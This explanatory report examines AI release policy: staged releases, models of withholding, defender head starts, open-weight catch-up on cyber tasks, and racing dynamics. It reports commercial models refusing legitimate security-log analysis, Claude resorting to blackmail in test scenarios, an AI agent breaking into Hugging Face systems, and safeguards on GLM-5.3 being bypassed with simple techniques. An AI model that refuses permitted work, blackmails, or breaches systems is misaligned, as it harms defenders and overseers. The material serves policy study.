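OpenAI divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It monitored websites and anonymous forums used to organise disinformation and abuse. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but they seemed to understand little about machine learning. Discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing the code needed for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues concluded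 that staged release mainly affected "the low and middle ends of the actor distribution". They could not monitor state agencies properly, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI was judging its own decision and could not see what would have happened if it had released everything in February. Low misuse might mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Altman later called the worry misplaced, which favours the second explanation. The last stage of the delay probably achieved least. Researchers at Cornell University picked fake news stories from the model's better attempts and asked people to rate how credible they were. People found stories from the 774-million-parameter version about as credible as those from the full model, and both about as credible as real New York Times articles.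 The smaller version came out in August, so anyone who wanted convincing fakes could already make them three months before the final release.

Defenders made some use of the nine months. OpenAI trained a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. It built the detector on RoBERTa, a different language model that is bad at generating text, so defenders did not need GPT-2's weights. They did need examples of its writing, and a detector trained on a small version's text did badly on a larger version's. OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, while it was still withholding the two largest, which helped defenders prepare without giving anyone access to those two.

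### A model of who is delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses the argument about delay as a calculation. If a lab keeps a model's weights to itself, skilled adversaries, such as a state agency or organised criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign lab to release something similar. Defenders, such as maintainers of free software, also want a substitute but often have fewer ways to get one.

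Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. Adversaries find one at a rate of *S* per year and defenders at a rate of *D*, so their average waits are 1/*S* and 1/*D* years. With the paper's illustrative values of *S* = 0.95 and *D* = 0.70, adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

The model counts early access for more than late access by discounting the future at a rate *r*. Someone who gets a substitute after *T* years and keeps it for good has e^(−*rT*)/*r* discounted years of access. Averaging over all possible waits gives *S*/[*r*(*S* + *r*)] for adversaries and the same expression with *D* for defenders. When the lab restricts the model, the adversaries' advantage is the difference between the two:

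(1/*r*) × [*S*/(*S* + *r*) − *D*/(*D* + *r*)]

This is positive only if *S* is larger than *D*. With a discount rate of 0.10, the terms in the brackets are 0.905 and 0.875, and multiplying their difference by 10 gives about 0.30 discounted years. If the lab released the weights at once, adversaries and defenders would both have the full 10 discounted years. Restriction takes 0.95 of those years from adversaries and 1.25 from defenders, which gives adversaries the 0.30-year advantage. That advantage falls to 0.18 years with the paper's own discount rate of 0.35.

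A lab could still be right to restrict the model, since doing so has delayed adversaries by about a year on average. The lab also has to consider people who would misuse a free download but would never steal weights or look for a black-market account. The next table shows how much release adds for each group, counting the full capability as 1 and subtracting the chance that the group would already have found a substitute.

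| Group | Rate of finding a substitute | Added by release, after one year | Added by release, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 a year | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 a year | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Casual misusers | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Release therefore helps casual misusers most, then defenders, and skilled adversaries least. This fits what OpenAI concluded about GPT-2, though the difference between the groups is an assumption in Commey's model, whereas OpenAI tried to observe it.

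Release can help adversaries more than defenders if a capability is more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the capability, so after a year release adds slightly more for adversaries. If an adversary already has a substitute, withholding the model doesn't hinder that adversary and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Only the harm it prevents other people from doing can then justify withholding the model.

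Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. When Commey narrowed or widened that range, the share for permanent restriction moved between 8% and 32%. The comparison is most useful for showing which facts would settle the argument. The benefits of access and the severity of irreversible losses mattered at least as much as how fast adversaries found substitutes.

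### A head start for defenders

A lab can give selected defenders the model first and everyone else later. The head start succeeds only if the defenders have their protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *m* per year and the head start lasts *w* years, the probability of this is:

[*m*/(*m* + *S*)] × [1 − e^(−(*m* + *S*)*w*)]

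At a deployment rate of 2, protection takes half a year on average. If the head start is three months and *S* is still 0.95, the formula gives 0.678 × 0.522, or about a 35% chance that protection is deployed first. There is a 17% chance that adversaries find a substitute first, and a 48% chance that neither happens within the three months.

Doubling the head start to six months raises the chance of success to 52%, while doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 57%. Even an endless head start would succeed only 68% of the time, because adversaries would sometimes find a substitute first. In Commey's bleaker example, with slow defenders and very fast adversaries, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

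These figures describe one typical defender. If a lab gave the model to a thousand organisations, only some would finish in time. Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. That seems right, provided someone outside the lab can confirm the milestones. Otherwise, a lab with a commercial reason to wait could always find a milestone that defenders had not reached.

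### From weights to a published method

Commey's main calculations concern weights, which a user can run as soon as they have the right computers. A published method takes longer to use because someone has to rebuild it first. The paper includes an extension for this delay, in which each group gets the capability when it finds a substitute or finishes putting the release to use, whichever comes first.

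The delay from withholding makes the most difference for casual misusers. If they can never turn a paper into a working tool, even with an AI agent, publishing the paper doesn't help them, but releasing the weights gives them nearly everything they need.

Which side rebuilds the method faster also matters. Suppose the invented lab publishes its method, and adversaries take three months to get it working while defenders take nine. With the earlier rates and a discount rate of 0.10, adversaries would have an advantage of about 0.34 discounted years, compared with 0.30 if the lab had said nothing. Both groups would have the method sooner, but defenders would be slightly further behind. In Commey's own tests, immediate release beat a head start only when defenders could use the release sooner than adversaries.

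To apply the model to a real paper, a lab would need to estimate other things, such as which groups have the computers and data the method needs. A partial substitute might be good enough for an attack but not for a defence. In the model, attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but rivals may publish something that reaches both on the same day.

Commey assumed the rates. The paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled adversaries take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many people attack only because a tool is easy to get.

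### How soon others catch up

Researchers have measured a related delay, the time it takes a model with downloadable weights to match the best closed models. The best evidence is on cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two open models from 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, based on its own index of cyber ability. The Decoder covered a separate estimate by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also collects estimates for general AI ability.

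| Estimate | Ability | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |

The cyber estimates roughly agree on a gap of about half a year. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed, but Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, and Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly. Different tests also give different estimates for the same period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months in December 2025, two months after Epoch AI had put it at about three months.

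How much withholding slows misuse also depends on the task. AISI gave the models 70 short problems, on which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. The network had no defenders, so neither test shows how soon anyone could carry out a real attack.

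If adversaries waited six months on average instead of Commey's 13, *S* would be 2, and the three-month head start would succeed about 32% of the time instead of 35%. The ceiling would drop from 68% to 50%. But an open model reaches defenders on the same day as adversaries, so *D* would rise too, and the adversaries' advantage from restriction might shrink or disappear. A state agency that steals weights doesn't have to wait for an open model.

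Casual misusers may have to wait longer, because they often lack the computers to run the best open models. Commey notes that the makers of Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, recommend running it on at least 64 specialised chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best systems within a year. Expensive hardware also delays some defenders, such as hospitals and volunteers.

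None of these figures isolates the effect of keeping research secret, because the leading labs withheld both weights and methods throughout, and their rivals also needed chips, data and skilled staff. Some of the half-year gap would remain even if the labs published all their methods. A rival can also match a model's ability by a different route, and then keeping the original method secret no longer protects anyone.

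### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

One case in 2026 came close to a test of giving defenders a head start. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

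Another company was already close. AISI saw similarly large jumps in cyber ability that April from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models.

The head start against open models ended in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai had delayed the release for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the rates used above, a two-week head start would succeed about 7% of the time. The extra work on safeguards doesn't seem to have achieved much either. Fasano and colleagues, who tested the released model for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

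*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Restriction had therefore delayed open-model users' access to this ability by less than five months. Anthropic ran the comparison and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it had some interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous, although the close result also made its own model look less special.

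GLM-5.3 may not have caught up in everything. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, counted back from its release, puts it level with the best closed models of around February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, released a month before GLM-5.3, was still far behind the leading American models on cyberattacks and could not complete the hardest stages. Restricting a model may therefore delay the most difficult attacks for longer than a single test suggests.

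### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the defenders with early access. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A good head start evidently helps a well-staffed software maker with automatic updates. Mozilla's experience is much weaker evidence about organisations that have to install other people's fixes on old equipment. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release said that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

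Restrictions can also delay defenders during an emergency. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Commey recounts that the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI later found that one of its own unreleased models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the break-in. Nobody knows how often defenders meet such refusals, but a hospital without engineers who could run an open model would have had no alternative.

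Even a successful fix can help attackers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But Mozilla publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the correction. Few people used to have that skill, but Anthropic found that advanced models have largely removed this obstacle.

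In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. When Shevlane and Dafoe made their case for publishing software flaws, they assumed that a patch would reach most users before many attackers could exploit the flaw. This assumption is now much weaker. Withholding the bug report does little good once the corrected code is public. Mozilla would protect users better by keeping the code private until the update is ready, or by shipping the update sooner.

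## How publication spreads capabilities and affects competition

Rival labs have the chips, data and staff to use research that would be useless to most criminals. If a lab published a cheap training method, its competitors could be using it within months. This would hurt the lab's business and might also change how carefully everyone builds the next generation of AI.

### What a rival learns from a paper

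A paper shows a rival lab that something can be done and which approach works, so the lab can skip many experiments that would have failed.

Google's 2017 transformer paper gave other labs a new design, evidence that it worked and details of how to build it. Most language systems then read text one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words in a passage together, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations at once. Google's researchers reported that it translated better than earlier systems after less training. They also reported that translations got worse if one part of the design had too few or too many copies, so later developers could skip those trials. OpenAI published its first GPT model, which was a transformer, a year later.

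*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the reconstructed gains in training efficiency, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to two changes. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, which DeepMind published in 2022. The estimate relies on extrapolation, and the study could only test innovations its researchers knew about. Still, it suggests that labs got much of their efficiency from work that anyone could read. Both changes improve efficiency more as computing power grows, so they helped big companies more than small ones.

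Just knowing that a lab has succeeded can speed up its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after one man had done it. Although little was public about how AlphaFold 2 worked, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.

Embargoes on papers also can't stop rivals from hiring the people who did the research. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team from his start-up, Character.ai.

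### What GPT-3's imitators saved

In 2022, Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to estimate how much publication helps imitators. He studied nine language models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020. The developers nearly always published the hyperparameters, but they kept the training code private for five of the models and fully released the training data for only one.

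To estimate what knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters was worth, Cottier asked a researcher who had trained large models at a company. The researcher thought that finding good hyperparameters took about 10% of a project's computing costs, while Cottier's own guess was 35%. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced about 16%. He then halved this because a team without GPT-3's hyperparameters could have started from those of similar models. He concluded that disclosing all the hyperparameters saves about 8% of the computing cost of replication, with a 90% confidence range of 1% to 20%. For GPT-3, that was about $440,000.

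EleutherAI based the settings of its model GPT-NeoX-20B on GPT-3's because searching for its own was impractical. Cottier looked at how long such projects took and estimated how much OpenAI's other choices mattered.

| What OpenAI did | Project affected | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the hyperparameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved two weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Withheld the training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | Cost two months | 1 to 6 months |
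| Withheld the training code | Meta's OPT-175B | Cost two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Withheld the data and the code for processing it | GPT-NeoX-20B | Cost four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The missing code delayed EleutherAI, most of whose contributors worked part-time, more than it delayed Meta. Cottier doubted that the leading labs gained much when others released the weights of GPT-3-like models. Those releases came more than two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had better models.

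These are informed guesses, and the estimate for hyperparameters depends heavily on one anonymous researcher and Cottier's intuition. They are still useful because they treat the parts of a release separately, unlike most arguments about openness. The figures for code are probably the most outdated, since AI agents can now write much of it, but a tested hyperparameter setting still saves someone an expensive training run.

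### More secrecy, but no longer delays

Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more closed each year, and they have broadly done so. Chinese labs now publish some of the most useful methods. DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text a model has read. It also published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, so the lab doesn't have to train a second model to predict how well an answer should score. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, used DeepSeek's attention method in its Kimi K2 model in 2025.

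Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models with downloadable weights are matching closed models sooner than they used to. They divided the recent history of language models into three periods and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. They estimate that the time has halved with each period. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. The leading American labs were publishing less as open models caught up, which suggests that secrecy may not slow rivals down much.

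Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the tests partly by personal taste. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap has grown slightly, to four months. It counts an open model as having caught up when its score is statistically hard to tell apart from that of an earlier closed model, and the gap would be six months if the open model had to score higher. Open models also do worse on questions their developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* puts them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. So the gap may not be closing, but there is little sign that secrecy has made it much wider.

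Rivals might have caught up even faster if the leading labs had published everything. They can also learn without papers by training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks the technique could make a lab's computing power several times more effective.

Computing power probably matters more than access to ideas. A published method helps most when a competitor already has everything else it needs to use it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A competitor that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still need trial and error even when they can use other people's discoveries. Ideas also flow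 in both directions, because OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers and apply them with far more chips.

### Bostrom's two answers about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom came to different conclusions about openness in the near future and openness during the final race to build superintelligent AI.

In the near future, openness mostly does good. Once someone has found an algorithm, other people can use it at almost no extra cost. But a company earns less from an idea its competitors can copy, so it may invest less in research. Bostrom could not say whether requiring every lab to publish would speed up or slow down progress. He thought a single lab that chose to publish more would probably speed it up, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time.

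Companies would still have some incentive to do research even if competitors could copy the results. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore. It can profit from the ore on its own land even if every other mining company copies the technique. Similarly, a lab with an unusually large supply of chips can get more out of a method it publishes than most readers can.

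The final race is different because openness shrinks the leader's advantage. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in their chips and data. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six months to build and test the controls that keep it safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, it would probably lose the race by waiting, perhaps to a lab that skips the controls. The leader faces the same problem if safety makes its system much slower. Openness also lets more labs get close to the front, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

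Bostrom pointed out that a lab might get the benefits of publishing without the danger by publishing early and stopping later, since its early ideas would have spread anyway by the time of the final race. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done roughly this, though partly for commercial reasons. But nobody can rely on a lab's promise to share advanced AI if the lab can stop sharing whenever it likes. It is also hard to tell when to stop. In 2017 the final race looked distant, but labs now use AI agents in much of their own research, so a method published today may still be new during the final race.

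### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a final race to build AI. Each of *n* teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

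A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

The choice depends on what the teams know:

- If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose *s* = μ/(*en*).
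- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, *s* is capped at 1. The last formula comes from the second team's incentive to overtake. To beat a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

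With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of skill μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether it needs to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone knows everything, even two very capable teams take risks if they are close together, so more information about rivals can raise the danger. The bottom row is an exception because, when enmity is low and skill matters little, a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead takes more care than one that knows only its own modest ability.

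More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60% if the teams know nothing, and from 42% to 67% if they know everything.

"Information" in this model means knowledge of how capable the teams are, not of how to build AI. A lab that announces a record test score but hides its method therefore still releases the kind of information that increases the risk in this model. Publishing the method too can increase the risk further by helping the second team catch up. If *e* = 1 and the leader's advantage falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its safety level falls by the same amount, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. On this model, a lab that wanted a safer race would keep both its results and its methods secret, but few companies with investors and customers could do that for long.

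### When secrecy makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), includes luck in its model of a race between two countries. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness". With their formula, a country ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 99% of the time if it is 10.

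When countries learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. The commercial AI market doesn't look very decisive, since labs keep overtaking one another and several of them survive. A race to build a system that could hold off all later rivals would be much more decisive. People who disagree about secrecy may be disagreeing about whether such a system is possible.

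Secrecy can also lead a competitor to overestimate its rivals. The rumour that set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort overstated what the company's rivals had solved. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take an interest in nuclear weapons, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information might not have stopped the American project, though. American investigators found out in late 1944 that the German project was far behind, and the Manhattan Project went on almost unchanged.

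Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

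The researchers had expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later look at the data, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this pattern was statistically weaker. Players could always see what their opponents had done, so the experiment can't show what secrecy would change. But it suggests that a lab might make its rivals more careful by letting them see its precautions.

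Two labs or countries that want to slow down together also have to trust each other, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make that harder. Secrecy and racing may also reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, makes public debate about the risks harder, and makes cooperation on safety research less likely.

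A leader can sometimes prevent a race by offering to share what it knows. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that had already published everything would have nothing left to offer, so the model supports conditional sharing more than free publication.

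Methods for making AI safe are the easiest kind of research to justify publishing. Bostrom thought that openness about them was unambiguously good, provided it didn't reveal too much else. A safety measure that a lab keeps secret protects only that lab's models. If the lab publishes it and it hardly slows a model down, rivals can adopt it without falling behind, and the lab benefits too if a disaster at a rival would also hurt it.

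### Who gets the power

Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. He also sketched a simple and, he admitted, unrealistic model of how secrecy favours large groups. Suppose advanced AI needs several key ideas, and someone working alone has about a 10% chance of finding each one in time. A group of ten researchers then has about a 63% chance, or 6.6 times as high. If three ideas are missing and nobody shares, the group is 6.6³, or about 290, times as likely as the individual to find them all. If other people have published two of the three, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to finish first.

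Publishing ideas spreads capabilities only if people have the chips to use them. Otherwise, it gives the advantage to whoever owns the most computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Albergotti in 2024 that without large-scale public computing, "a really narrow set of actors" would hold many insights that were hard to publish. Stanford researchers were complaining that they didn't have enough computing power even for their doctoral work. They could read every paper from the leading labs but couldn't test most of the findings. This evidence suggests that publishing prevents a monopoly on knowledge but does much less to help people without enough computing power use it.

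Spreading power more widely is not always safer. Bostrom worried that some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. In that case, having many independent developers would increase both the number of people who could start a catastrophe and the number who would have to agree to prevent one.

### The influence a secretive lab gives up

A lab that publishes can get others to work the way it does. NVIDIA released the code for its Megatron language model but not the weights. The code encouraged people to train models on NVIDIA's chips. Releasing the weights might have let some of them skip the training. EleutherAI had far less money than Meta, but Meta used part of the Pile, a data set EleutherAI had published, to train OPT-175B.

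DeepSeek is probably the best recent evidence that one lab's release can influence others. After it released its reasoning model, several other Chinese labs released open models. According to Epoch AI, these included Baidu, which had previously insisted on closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason for the change. This kind of influence can also shift quickly from one lab to another. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that the open models people talked about had almost always been Meta's Llamas, but over the past year had all come from China.

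Nobody seems to have measured how much influence labs gain by publishing, but labs that keep their methods secret clearly still have some. OpenAI didn't explain how to build o1, but it set much of the field's agenda by releasing it, because the product showed everyone what to aim for. OpenAI has also influenced release policy. The Israeli company AI21 Labs trained a model like GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's cautious release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, although it didn't think the risks justified the delay.

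Publishing influential research isn't necessarily profitable. Nearly every leading language model uses some form of the transformer, which Google published, but OpenAI made the first hugely popular product with it. A company that mainly wants profit might reasonably withhold its research and give up the influence, but an organisation that wants to change how others build AI, as MIRI did, loses much more by doing so.

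## What outsiders can check when labs choose what to publish

Customers, officials and other researchers rely heavily on a lab's own papers and test results to judge its models, especially models they can't use themselves. If the lab releases favorable results more readily than unfavorable ones, these readers will think too well of its models, even if every paper is accurate.

### How accurate papers can mislead

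Suppose a lab runs 100 safety tests on a model, which passes 60 and fails 40. Managers approve papers on 54 of the passes and 10 of the failures. Every paper is accurate, and anyone who repeated a test would get the same result. But a reader who counts the published results finds 54 passes out of 64, or 84%, when the true pass rate is 60%.

The error comes from the difference between the two release rates. This lab published 90% of its passes and 25% of its failures, so a pass was 3.6 times as likely to appear as a failure. That raised the odds of a pass from the true 1.5 (60 to 40) to 5.4 in the published papers. If the lab had released 25% of each, readers would have seen 15 passes and 10 failures, which gives the correct odds from 25 papers instead of 64. A lab can therefore leave a more accurate public record while publishing less.

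A delay can have the same effect. If the lab published its passes immediately and its failures six months later, readers would see only passes for the first six months.

Outsiders can tell that results are missing if they know how many tests the lab ran, but not by checking the papers one by one, because there is nothing wrong with the papers themselves. The 36 missing results could all be passes or all be failures, so the true pass rate is between 54% and 90%. That range is wide, but it gives readers a reason not to trust the 84%. The advisory group AGMAI wanted labs to report failed attempts in mathematics for a similar reason.

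Universities and journals also favour striking positive results, but when many groups can study the same thing, one may publish what another left out. However, only the developer and the people it gives access to can test an unreleased model.

Publishing bad news can also hurt a lab. Anthropic got hostile headlines in 2025 after it reported that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in artificial test scenarios. A competitor that had found the same behaviour and said nothing would have avoided those headlines.

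### What the Transparency Index measures

Since 2023 a group of researchers, many of them at Stanford, has scored AI companies on how much they disclose. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). A foundation model is a large general model that developers can adapt to many uses. Companies earn points on 100 indicators, which cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, its properties and risks, and how people use it after release.

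| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies, which could add new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, and the researchers' own search for six |

The three editions measured slightly different things, so the rise in average scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025 may not mean that companies became more open and then less so. Much of the 2024 rise came from letting companies submit information they had never published. On average, each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators for the first time, adding new subjects and setting stricter standards for several old ones. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney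 for the first time, and all four scored below the average.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. The 17-point fall is therefore partly due to harder questions, a different set of companies and fewer company-written reports.

Tougher criteria explain at most part of the decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, and no change of criteria can explain that. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but took the bottom two places in 2025, even though all six faced the same new criteria.

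Releasing a model's weights didn't guarantee a good score. The five developers whose main models had downloadable weights did better on average than the eight others, but mostly because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. DeepSeek's weights don't show where the training text came from, how much computing power went into the model or what people use it for. These are among the subjects Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about.

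However, a low score can understate what outsiders can learn. Anyone with enough chips can run safety tests on a downloadable model and publish the failures, whether or not DeepSeek wants them to. They can test a closed model only through hosted access, and they must rely on what the company reports about an unreleased one.

A high score also doesn't mean that the published results are representative, because a company can earn points for describing its safety tests while leaving out the worst results. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report a wide range of tests on their main models but don't describe the methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can do well on a test if it saw the answers during training.

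### What company papers leave out

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at which subjects companies publish on. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

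Most of the companies' papers were about how to train and test models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people use a model, such as bad medical advice, misinformation, manipulation and copyright violations. They found that 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with any of these risks.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
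|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
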